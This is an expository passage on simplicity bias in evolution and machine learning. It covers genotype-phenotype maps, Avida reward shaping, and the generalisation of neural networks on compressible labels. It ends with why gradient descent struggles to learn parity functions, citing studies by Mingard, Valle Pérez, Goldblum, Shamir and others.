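The pattern in nature is similar, though harder to interpret. Among 1,778 protein complexes with six subunits, three arrangements account for 76.8 per cent of cases, and the common arrangements have few types of binding site. RNA molecules of 30 units can fold into roughly three million structures, but a database of natural molecules contains only 17,603 of them, mostly the more compressible ones. The correlation between a structure's frequency in the database and its frequency among random sequences was 0.71. For coarser descriptions of 100-unit molecules, it was 0.92.

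Symmetric proteins may also have practical advantages, so the natural data alone cannot show how much of the bias toward symmetry is due to mutation. The tile simulation shows that mutation alone can produce a strong bias, and in the RNA comparison, random sequences predict natural frequencies well. Johnston and colleagues accept that the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes.

The bias toward simple phenotypes affects search because selection can only act on what mutation has already produced. If two phenotypes would earn equal scores, the simpler one will usually appear first. A more complex phenotype may never appear, even if it would score somewhat higher. Randomly initialised neural networks show a similar bias.

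### Logic circuits of different complexity

Digital circuits provide targets whose complexity can be defined exactly. *Evolving Complexity is Hard* (2022) treats a circuit of logic gates as the genotype and the function it computes as the phenotype. A function with n inputs is a list of 2^n output bits, so there are 65,536 functions of four inputs. The complexity of a function is the smallest number of gates needed to compute it.

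Among random circuits with three or four inputs, some functions were at least a billion times more common than others. Complex functions were rare, which made them harder to find. Mutations were also more likely to change a circuit's function if that function was complex.

The difficulty also depends on the available parts. When these included the XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, sampling one type of circuit found every function. Without XOR, it found only about two-thirds of them. This is a small-scale version of how Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language.

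A suitable search could still find circuits for complex functions. It keeps one circuit and randomly changes a gate or connection. It accepts the new circuit if it computes the same function as before, or if its output differs from the target in fewer positions. With 80 gates available, this search consistently found circuits for randomly chosen functions of six inputs, whose truth tables contain 64 patternless bits. It also found a circuit for the parity function of seven inputs.

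Giving credit for every correct output bit helps the search reach such rare targets, much as the distance function does for strings. Drift also helps, since most gates in a large circuit may be inactive. A mutation to an inactive gate has no immediate effect, but it changes what later mutations can achieve. More complex targets therefore take more search to find, but their complexity doesn't determine whether a search succeeds.

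### Mutations biased towards simplicity

An experimenter can also bias the mutations themselves instead of relying on the encoding. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* describes a study in which Hector Zenil and his colleagues did this while evolving artificial genetic networks towards chosen targets. Each network was a table of ones and zeros that recorded which genes interact. In one version, mutations were uniformly random, and in the other, they were more likely if they produced a table with lower estimated algorithmic complexity.

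Such a bias can be strong. For example, suppose that a table has 100 entries and that each extra bit of complexity halves a mutation's probability. If one flip completes a regular pattern and gives a result 5 bits simpler than any other flip would, it is 32 times as likely as each of the other 99. Its probability is about 24 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without the bias.

Networks with biased mutations reached their targets significantly faster. Regular sections also formed in the tables and tended to persist, because few mutations could make them simpler. Zenil compared these sections to genes.

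The speed-up is expected if the targets are regular. On patternless targets, the same bias should slow the search because it pulls the tables away from the target. Quanta Magazine reports that Lee Spector, a computer scientist who works on evolving programs, doubted that the result would extend beyond the specific problem Zenil explored. Most experts were also sceptical that it applied to biology, since no known natural mechanism estimates algorithmic complexity and adjusts mutations accordingly.

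Spector also warned that rewarding short programs during evolution can remove code that later generations would have needed. Shortening programs after evolution avoids this risk. He and his colleagues cut evolved programs this way to as little as a quarter of their original length, and the shorter programs generalised better to new data.

### Rewarding the steps to a complex function

The experiments so far varied the complexity of the target. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, kept the target the same and changed the list of rewards. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for computing time. Programs that performed logic functions on input numbers received extra time, so they could reproduce faster.

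The most complex of the rewarded functions was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two input bits are equal. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU needs at least five NAND operations. With the richer set of gates in *Evolving Complexity is Hard*, two gates are enough.

In one set of 50 populations, the experimenters rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions. The reward for performing the simplest was a doubling of the program's speed, and the reward for EQU was a 32-fold increase. In another set of 50, they rewarded EQU alone.

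| Rewards | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The shorter list is the simpler specification. Identifying each of the eight extra functions among the 16 logic functions of two inputs takes about 4 bits, and specifying the size of its reward takes a couple more, so the longer list needs only about 50 more bits. Those bits make a large difference to the search. When only EQU earns a reward, a program with four of the five operations in place gets no more computing time for them than a program with none, so the objective is close to a needle function over programs.

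Rewards for simpler functions let selection preserve partial progress. Suppose a complex function needs five changes, and each occurs in one offspring in 1,000. All five will occur together in about one offspring in 10^15. If every change brings a reward and spreads before the next is needed, all five take a total of about 5,000 offspring on average. The real difference was smaller because useful pieces can also accumulate by chance without a reward, and not every step toward EQU earned one.

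The programs that first performed EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but many earlier changes had made that last step possible. Some of those changes were harmful when they first appeared. No single intermediate function was essential, so the designers only had to reward enough simpler functions to leave some route to EQU open, without knowing the exact route in advance. Shaped rewards serve a similar purpose in reinforcement learning.

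The longer list of rewards made EQU reachable, but 27 of the 50 populations never evolved it. Programs could also do well by performing only the simpler functions.

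## Neural networks trained on compressible and incompressible labels

Neural networks can fit training labels that follow no rule, but they can predict the labels of new inputs only if there is a rule to find. If the target, meaning the full table of correct labels for every possible input, is compressible, a network makes far fewer errors on new inputs, while its error on the training examples usually changes much less. Even before training, networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, and this bias seems to explain much of the difference.

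### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) recount in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that networks did not take much longer to memorise the random labels than to learn the correct ones. A network trained on random labels can only guess the random label of a new photograph, so it is right about one time in ten. Networks trained on the correct labels generalised well even without weight decay (shrinking all the weights slightly at each step) or the other techniques engineers use to discourage memorising.

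Random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs contain about 166,000 bits, because a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits. A network that memorises them all cannot have a description much shorter than that. This requirement is easy to meet, because a million 32-bit weights take up 32 million bits.

Incompressible labels can prevent a good fit, but only when there are too many for the network to store. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) prove in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that, with very high probability, no model of bounded size can do appreciably better than guessing on random labels once there are enough of them, even on the training examples.

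The effect on training time was larger in a much smaller experiment. In *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, Franco (2001) trained a network with seven hidden units on each of the 65,536 functions that turn four bits into one. He measured a function's complexity by how often flipping one input bit changes the output. The network trained on half of the 16 inputs. Franco used another quarter to choose when to stop training and tested the network on the remaining quarter.

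| Share of one-bit flips that change the output | Functions | Passes through the data to reach a training error of 0.25 | Correct answers on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 96 | 13 | 88% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8,416 | 67 | 65% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34,092 | 114 | 46% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 424 | 158 | 40% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 195 | 35% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 2 | 208 | 50% |

Functions in the largest group took about nine times as long to learn as those in the second row. But the network still fitted nearly all of them, with an average training error of about 1 per cent for the largest group after 750 passes. The networks that memorised CIFAR-10 had far more spare capacity than a network with seven hidden units, which may be why random labels slowed them so little.

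### Random weights usually produce simple functions

A network that can memorise any set of labels has no obvious reason to generalise. A Boolean function of seven bits has 128 inputs. After training on 64 of them, a network could label the other 64 in 2^64 ways (about 18 billion billion), all of which fit the training data equally well. To generalise, the network needs a bias towards some of these labellings, and that bias has to match the target function.

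Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for such a preference in untrained networks. They took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, and drew its weights at random. They recorded its output for each of the 128 possible input combinations as a 128-bit string, which fully describes the function the network computes. They repeated this up to 10 billion times and counted how often each string appeared.

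There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such strings. Some functions came up many times, although 10 billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all the strings were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function ranked r has a probability of 1/(r × ln 2^128), so the most common function accounts for about 1.1 per cent of draws.

All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f obeyed the same kind of bound that Johnston and colleagues used for evolved shapes:

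P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

The theory behind the bound proves only that any bias in a network must be a simplicity bias of this form, not that the network has one. The evidence for a bias therefore comes from the sampling, which can measure probabilities only down to about one in 10 billion. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this assumes that Zipf's law holds far beyond the range they could observe. They also found a strong link between probability and simplicity in a four-layer image network, using the labels it gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a different measure of complexity.

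### Weakening the bias

Networks might have a simplicity bias but generalise for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by comparing networks with stronger and weaker simplicity biases on the same targets.

Networks with ReLUs, the usual hidden units, are unsuitable for this comparison because their simplicity bias hardly changes with the size of the initial weights. In networks with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, large initial weights make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the simplicity bias weakens. Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for the strongly biased network and 8 for the weakly biased one.

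The targets were functions of seven bits with different Lempel-Ziv complexities. For each target, the experimenters trained each network from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped when it made no training errors, and tested it on the other 64. They also included an unbiased learner, which picks at random from all the functions that fit the training data.

On simple targets, the strongly biased network had a much lower generalisation error than the weakly biased one. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on the most complex ones. The unbiased learner did no better than chance on any target. All three learners fitted the training data perfectly, so these differences did not show up in their training errors.

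The networks also made different mistakes. On the targets that Mingard and colleagues examined in detail, the strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network typically learned a more complex one.

The size of the initial weights could also affect the course of training, so the comparison alone does not prove that the initial bias is responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the results from a calculation that leaves out the training method. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs agrees with m random training examples with a probability of about

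(1 − ε)^m

A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions, then multiplied the average by how often random weights produced functions of that complexity. The result estimates how complex the learned function will be.

These estimates captured the main trends for both networks, across different targets and amounts of training data. This is good evidence that gradient descent largely preserves the bias of the random weights, at least in small networks. The training method could still improve generalisation, and Mingard and colleagues expect it to matter more for explaining why some successful networks outperform others.

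### Why a moderate bias is not enough

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network produces the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as it would if all functions were equally likely. It still generalises badly because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the network may still produce a complex function most of the time, even though each one is rare.

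Suppose random weights produce a function of complexity K with a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. Multiplying by the number of functions gives the total for that level of complexity:

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution for the strongly biased network. If α is less than 1, the total grows exponentially with K.

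A rough calculation can show how much this matters by comparing the target's weight with the combined weight of all the unrelated functions that happen to fit the labels. Suppose the target has a complexity of 30 bits and the learner has seen 64 of its labels. Suppose also that there are 2^K functions at each complexity level K from 0 to 127, and that a function unrelated to the target matches all 64 labels with probability 2^(−64).

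| Strength of the bias, α | Odds between the target and unrelated functions that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 130 million to 1 for the target |
| 0.8 | about 3,200 to 1 for the target |
| 0.5 | about 79,000 to 1 against the target |
| 0 (no bias) | about 2 × 10^19 to 1 against the target |

When α is 0.5, the target is 2^35 times as probable as any particular function of complexity 100, yet the learner will almost certainly choose a function other than the target. The calculation ignores functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs. These are likely to fit the training data, but choosing one would cause few errors.

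With α equal to 1, the odds favour the target if its complexity is below 57 bits. The threshold rises by one bit with each extra training example, so a more complex target requires more data. A patternless target with a complexity of about 128 bits would require nearly all of its 128 labels for training, leaving almost none to predict.

A designer could also deal with the excess of complex functions by banning them. Mingard and colleagues tried this with 100 training examples, discarding every function above a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. They generalised best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further steadily increased the unbiased learner's error but barely affected the strongly biased network, which rarely learned complex functions.

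Learning theory gives a similar account of the unbiased learner. If it chooses among N functions and fits m examples perfectly, then with 95 per cent confidence its generalisation error is at most

(ln N + ln 20) / m

With 100 examples and 2^30 permitted functions, the error is at most 24 per cent. With 2^100 functions, the formula gives a limit of 72 per cent, which is no guarantee because it is worse than guessing.

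A preference for simplicity has a practical advantage over a strict limit: the designer doesn't need to know how complex the target is. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate this by fitting curves with a single high-degree polynomial, penalising higher-degree terms more heavily. It did at least about as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and as well as an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful.

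### Compressible labels in real datasets

A simplicity bias is useful in practice only if real labels are compressible. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether they are by using trained networks to compress the labels of existing datasets. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and a standard coding method can store the correct label in about −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave that label. If a network gave the correct label a probability of 90 per cent for every photograph in CIFAR-10, each label would take 0.15 bits instead of 3.3, and all 50,000 would take about 7,600 bits instead of 166,000.

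Decoding the labels also requires the network, so this saves space only if the network fits into the remaining 158,000 bits or so. Goldblum and colleagues therefore compressed the networks and included the code for the architecture and the decompressor in the total. That total was still well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

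These totals are upper bounds on the complexity of the labels given the inputs, so the labels are compressible. It is less certain how far this extends to other problems, because researchers tend to publish datasets on which they expect learning to work, and a problem with patternless labels is unlikely to become a benchmark.

The same bias seems to help with very different kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tables, such as records of airline delays, into images by making each column a pixel, then trained convolutional networks on them. The networks performed well even though they are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, and neighbouring columns of a table may not be.

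A guarantee based only on the compressed size of the trained networks accounted for most of this performance. With confidence 1 − δ, it limits the error on new inputs to

training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the network's description in bits and n is the number of examples. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and has 50,000 examples, the second term is about 26 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a very large network can have a useful guarantee if it compresses well.

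Mingard and colleagues repeated their comparison on images, training tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 until the networks made no training errors. Larger initial weights and extra layers, both of which weaken the simplicity bias, made generalisation worse. When they corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the digit labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. The networks were too large to repeat the full calculation, so the evidence that the same mechanism is at work is that the results resemble those for seven-bit functions.

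### Simple sequences in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can check directly whether it favours simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues did this for GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. They built number sequences from short formulas that use addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it.

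The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the smaller versions did. This preference could reflect the training text, which contains many regular sequences.

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training text, Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. They had it generate ten-symbol binary sequences, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. A constant sequence has complexity 1 and an alternating one has complexity 2. Fair coin flips would produce a constant sequence twice in 1,024 tries on average, but the untrained model produced them much more often. Trained versions of GPT-2 produced them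 more often still.

Untrained language models therefore have a simplicity bias too, but the GPT-2 experiment detects only repetition. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 follows a simple rule but never repeats, so the experiment does not show that an untrained model would favour it over a patternless sequence.

### Targets on which the bias hurts

Under the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, every learner's accuracy on new inputs averages 50 per cent over all functions with two possible outputs. A learner that does better than chance on simple functions must therefore do worse than chance on others. In Franco's experiment, the network's accuracy did average 50 per cent. It got 88 per cent right on one group of very regular functions, but only 35 to 41 per cent right in the groups where flipping one input bit changes the output between 60 and 90 per cent of the time.

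The network probably did worse than guessing because it tended to give similar inputs the same label. That helps when flipping an input bit seldom changes the output, but hurts when it usually does. A learner that tended to give similar inputs different labels would have done better on such targets.

On seven-bit functions, the strongly biased network tended to choose a function simpler than the target. An even stronger bias might worsen this problem, making complex functions so hard to find that the network could not learn them from any reasonable amount of data. Mingard and colleagues point out this risk but could not strengthen the bias enough to test it. HyperNEAT, an evolutionary search method, has comparable difficulty with exceptions to a regular pattern.

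### Which kind of simplicity networks prefer

Franco's measure can disagree completely with description length. Its highest category contains only the parity function and its opposite, yet parity has a very short description. Fortnow's 24-bit example is part of a table for parity, and Lempel-Ziv complexity also failed to detect its rule. So some functions that a short program can compute may count as complex on the measures that best match what networks learn easily.

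Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity on seven-bit functions, including Lempel-Ziv complexity, the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and how sensitive its output is to changes in the input. A function's probability under random weights correlated with all of them. The measures also correlated with each other but differed in which regularities they detected, so the results do not show that description length is the property that matters.

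For images, the evidence is even less specific. Both Mingard and colleagues and Valle Pérez and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between labels are packed around the data. A low value means that small changes to an image seldom change its label. The ratio is therefore closer to Franco's measure than to Kolmogorov complexity. The image experiments support a bias towards functions that change slowly, many of which are also compressible.

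### Weight norms and short programs

A more direct link to Kolmogorov complexity comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The paper concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly until they produce an answer and can therefore run any program. Their weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Musat proves that, as the complexity of the function f grows without limit,

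smallest (‖θ‖_p)^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where θ is the list of weights of a network that computes f, and (‖θ‖_p)^p is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If every weight is either 0 or δ, the left-hand side is just the number of weights that are not zero.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Describing a network with N non-zero weights requires the location of each one, which takes about log2 N bits per weight, so the resulting program is about N log2 N bits long. Conversely, the choice of which weights are non-zero can store a program, at about log2 N bits per weight, and a small added circuit can read and run it. A function therefore has a network with small weights if and only if it has a short program.

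For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. But the ratio approaches its limit slowly, and at this length the construction in Musat's proof uses about 376,000 weights to store the program, more than seven times as many.

The theorem suggests a reason weight decay helps networks generalise. If the penalty on large weights has the right strength, the best possible network compresses the data almost as well as the best explanation under the universal distribution. Musat leaves open whether gradient descent finds that network.

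The theorem does not explain the simplicity bias of random weights either. Musat considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. Small weights and simple functions go together at the optimum, but randomly drawn weights need not be small or compute a simple function.

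### The complexity of trained weights

Another way to connect learning with compression is to measure the complexity of the weights during training. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) round each weight to a small number of bits and collect the first bits of all the weights in one table, the second bits in another, and so on. They cut each table into blocks of four by four bits and look up the complexity of each block in a catalogue made by simulating many small computers. A block counts as simple if these computers often print it. They then add up the complexities and divide by the same sum for random weights to measure how much structure the network has acquired.

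In networks trained to recognise clothing, this ratio fell and accuracy on new images rose as the number of training examples increased. In a separate run, the ratio began to rise again when the network started to overfit, continuing to improve on the training data while getting worse on new images.

The clearest case was a network that learned arithmetic modulo 97. It fitted its training examples within the first few passes but took about 1,000 passes to generalise, a delay known as grokking. The estimated complexity of its weights stayed high until it generalised, then fell. The training labels were the same throughout and followed a short rule, so compressible labels do not ensure that the first solution a network finds is simple.

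Training can lower the estimated complexity of a network's weights only slightly. In one test, a trained network with 86 per cent accuracy still had 95.5 per cent of the estimated complexity of random weights. Most of the structure is in the first few bits of each weight, and the later bits remain close to random. The result also depends on the estimator, because estimates from ordinary file compression and from an older method based on the same catalogue had no meaningful relationship with learning. These experiments vary the amount of data and the length of training, so they provide little evidence about how the compressibility of the labels affects the weights.

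### Simplicity relative to a trained model

The length of a target's description from scratch may be the wrong quantity to measure for a network that has already learned a lot. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. They ask how much shorter that program can be with access to a language model's weights.

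An exact description of a set of labels can be long even when a simple rule gets most of them right. Setting a target score removes this problem. Suppose a simple rule gives the right label for 90 per cent of a million inputs, and the exceptions are scattered at random. With two possible labels, the exact table takes about 469,000 bits to describe, almost all of them for the exceptions. A program that only needs to be right 90 per cent of the time can leave them out and use the simple rule alone.

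Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work. A program could contain compressed training examples, a small set of changes to the model's weights, or a compressed prompt. They counted these contents and the program's own code toward its length, but not the model or the standard software libraries. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion weights on school mathematics, translation and following instructions.

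For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Models that had only learned to predict text typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. Models trained further to follow instructions and solve problems reached the same scores with much shorter programs.

A trained model therefore acts as a programming language in which certain tasks have short descriptions. The choice of language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but here the constant can be as large as the model itself. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 48 billion bits, about 40,000 times the size of the 151-kilobyte program.

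## Short rules that gradient descent fails to learn

The simplicity bias of neural networks does not help them learn every rule that has a short description. The standard counterexample is the parity function, which gives whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Elementary algebra can recover such a rule from a few dozen examples, but ordinary networks trained on the same kind of labels often label new inputs no better than chance once the strings have about 30 bits.

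### Parity over an unknown set of bits

A parity rule labels an n-bit string 1 if a fixed subset of its positions holds an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Recording which positions are in the subset takes one bit per position, so the rule takes at most n bits plus a constant to specify. For 30-bit strings, this short description determines more than a billion labels.

A small network can represent the rule. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes one with a single hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units, where |S| is the number of chosen bits. The label depends only on how many of those bits are ones. Each hidden unit adds up the bits and subtracts a different threshold, and the output layer combines the results into a zigzag that alternates between the two labels as the count increases.

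To recover S by algebra, let s_i be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives an equation for whether the sum of s_i over the positions where the string has a 1 is odd or even. Suppose the strings have three bits, and 100, 110 and 011 all have the label 1. The first example gives s_1 = 1. In the second, s_1 + s_2 is odd, so s_2 = 0. In the third, s_2 + s_3 is odd, so s_3 = 1. For strings of n bits, Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about n³ operations. With 30 bits and 40 random examples, the chance that the equations do not determine S is below 0.1 per cent.

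### Why the gradient reveals so little

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so with labels written as +1 and −1, the average product of their labels is zero. A guess at S that is wrong about even one position is therefore no more accurate than a coin flip. Accuracy across the candidate subsets is a needle function that peaks at S and is 50% everywhere else.

Gradient descent adjusts weights instead of guessing subsets, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove that it faces a similar problem. Let p(x) be the network's output for input x, and h(x) the correct label. The loss is the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))² over all inputs. Its gradient with respect to one weight is

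average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the second average depends on the target. It measures the correlation between g and the target parity.

The 2^n parities are mutually uncorrelated, so one can treat them as perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's correlations with all the parities add up to the average of g². If every parity is equally likely to be the target, the expected squared correlation is that average divided by 2^n. Adding up over all the weights gives

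expected squared size of the part that reveals the target ≤ G² / 2^n

where G² is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For 30 bits, the right-hand side is about a billionth of G².

The informative part of the gradient is therefore typically about G/33,000 long. A gradient estimated from 1,000 random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/32, about a thousand times larger. Reducing the error to the size of the informative part would take about 2^30 examples, as many as there are inputs.

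The bound applies to any network whose output changes smoothly with its weights, for both squared error and common classification losses. Extra layers or units do not help unless they make G enormous. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) explains that if the gradient barely depends on the target, the outcome of training probably does not depend on the target either.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities, using one hidden layer with ten ReLU units per input bit. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs got longer. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

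### Statistical queries, batch size and precision

Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998) explains why Gaussian elimination can learn parities when methods that rely on averages cannot. Kearns studied learners that never see individual examples. Such a learner can only query how often some property holds among all labelled inputs, for instance how often the third bit and the label are both 1, and it receives an answer correct to within an allowed error τ. Kearns showed that nearly every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable from examples was also efficiently learnable in this way, but proved that parities are not.

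By the same Pythagorean reasoning, at most 1/(4τ²) parities can move the answer to a given query by more than τ from the answer that coin-flip labels would give. The coin-flip answer is acceptable for all the other parities, so it does not distinguish between them. If τ is 0.001, each query rules out at most 250,000 parities. There are about 10^30 parities on 100 bits, so a learner could need about 5 × 10^24 queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the general result, which is that the learner needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers.

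Gradient descent on the average loss is a method of this kind, because each component of the gradient is an average over examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, instead computes each step from a small batch of examples. Abbe and Sandon point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the 2017 bound does not rule this method out, because the gradients for individual inputs can contain enough information to reconstruct the parity even though their average contains almost none.

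*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what stochastic gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size, b, and the size of the rounding steps in the gradient, ρ, where the gradient's components lie between −1 and 1. If b grows faster than log(n)/ρ², stochastic gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can, so it cannot learn parities efficiently. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. With ρ = 1/1,024, imitation is possible for batches smaller than 128, while the negative result applies only to batches of well over a million.

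Many ordinary training runs meet the precision and batch-size conditions for imitation. Rounding steps of one part in 16 million, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, allow batches of up to about two million. The limit on statistical queries therefore does not fully explain why ordinary networks fail on parity. But the positive result concerns networks whose structure and starting weights make training carry out the chosen algorithm step by step, and a standard network with random starting weights is not set up this way.

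### Why a known parity is hard too

Another limitation of Kearns's theorem is that, although every method of this type fails on some parity, the hard parity may differ from method to method. A program that always outputs the parity of all n bits, for example, learns that rule without any data. This rule has the shortest description of any parity because there is no subset to specify, yet standard networks have as much trouble with it as with parities of fewer bits.

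Shoshani and Shamir proved that networks with one hidden ReLU layer fail to learn any fixed parity over enough bits when their weights start as normally distributed random values and training adds a little random noise at every step. The number of steps needed for any noticeable progress grows exponentially with |S|, the number of bits in the parity.

The proof relies on the weak correlation between each hidden unit's on-off state and the parity. With random weights, the mean squared correlation is less than 6e^(−|S|/4), which is below one in 10 billion when S has 100 positions. The weights therefore receive almost no guidance and drift much as they would under the noise alone. The theorem's constants are loose, so for a run of a million steps it guarantees nothing unless S has about 250 positions or more. In experiments, learning becomes difficult when S is far smaller.

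Whether gradient descent learns a short rule depends on the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory, can learn the parity of all the bits. It only has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a one. The rule is therefore simple in a form the LSTM can learn, whereas a network with a single hidden layer must combine all the bits at once.

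### Sparse parities and the long plateau

Networks can learn parities that involve only a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to output the parity of two, three or four unknown bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with new random examples at every step. They tried 15 network designs and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With a suitable learning rate, every combination of these settings reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs.

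The error usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The number of candidate subsets grows at a similar rate.

| Bits in the parity, out of 50 | Candidate subsets | Bits needed to specify the subset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 14.3 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | 33.3 |
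| 25 | about 126 trillion | 46.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |

For small k, longer descriptions go with longer searches, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of candidates. The last row is an exception, since the parity of all 50 bits needs no bits to specify the subset but is still hard for standard networks to learn.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that training does not spend the long plateau trying subsets at random until it hits the right one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Training time also depended mostly on the starting weights and changed little when only the examples changed. And very wide networks trained more slowly than they would if each unit were searching independently.

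In the simplest case, a single unit's weights all start at 1, and the unit switches on when at least half of its inputs are +1. The gradient for the weight on input bit i is the correlation between this majority vote and the product of bit i and the target parity. If bit i is one of the target's k bits, it cancels, and the product is a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the weights on the target's bits receive slightly larger gradients.

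Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Training gradually amplifies the relevant weights, but the error hardly changes until the network has nearly found the whole subset. During this plateau, the progress shows up in the largest change in any weight since training began.

The main proof for standard networks requires special starting weights and batches of about n^k examples, though in experiments training also worked with batches of one. The original power law didn't hold for longer strings, where the number of training steps rose faster. When trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples, some networks fitted the training labels long before they could label new strings correctly, another case of grokking.

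### Leap complexity

A target is easier to learn if part of it gives away some of the relevant bits. With labels and bits written as +1 and −1, a parity is simply the product of its bits, and any function of the bits is a weighted sum of such products. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare these two targets:

- z_1z_2z_3z_4
- z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4

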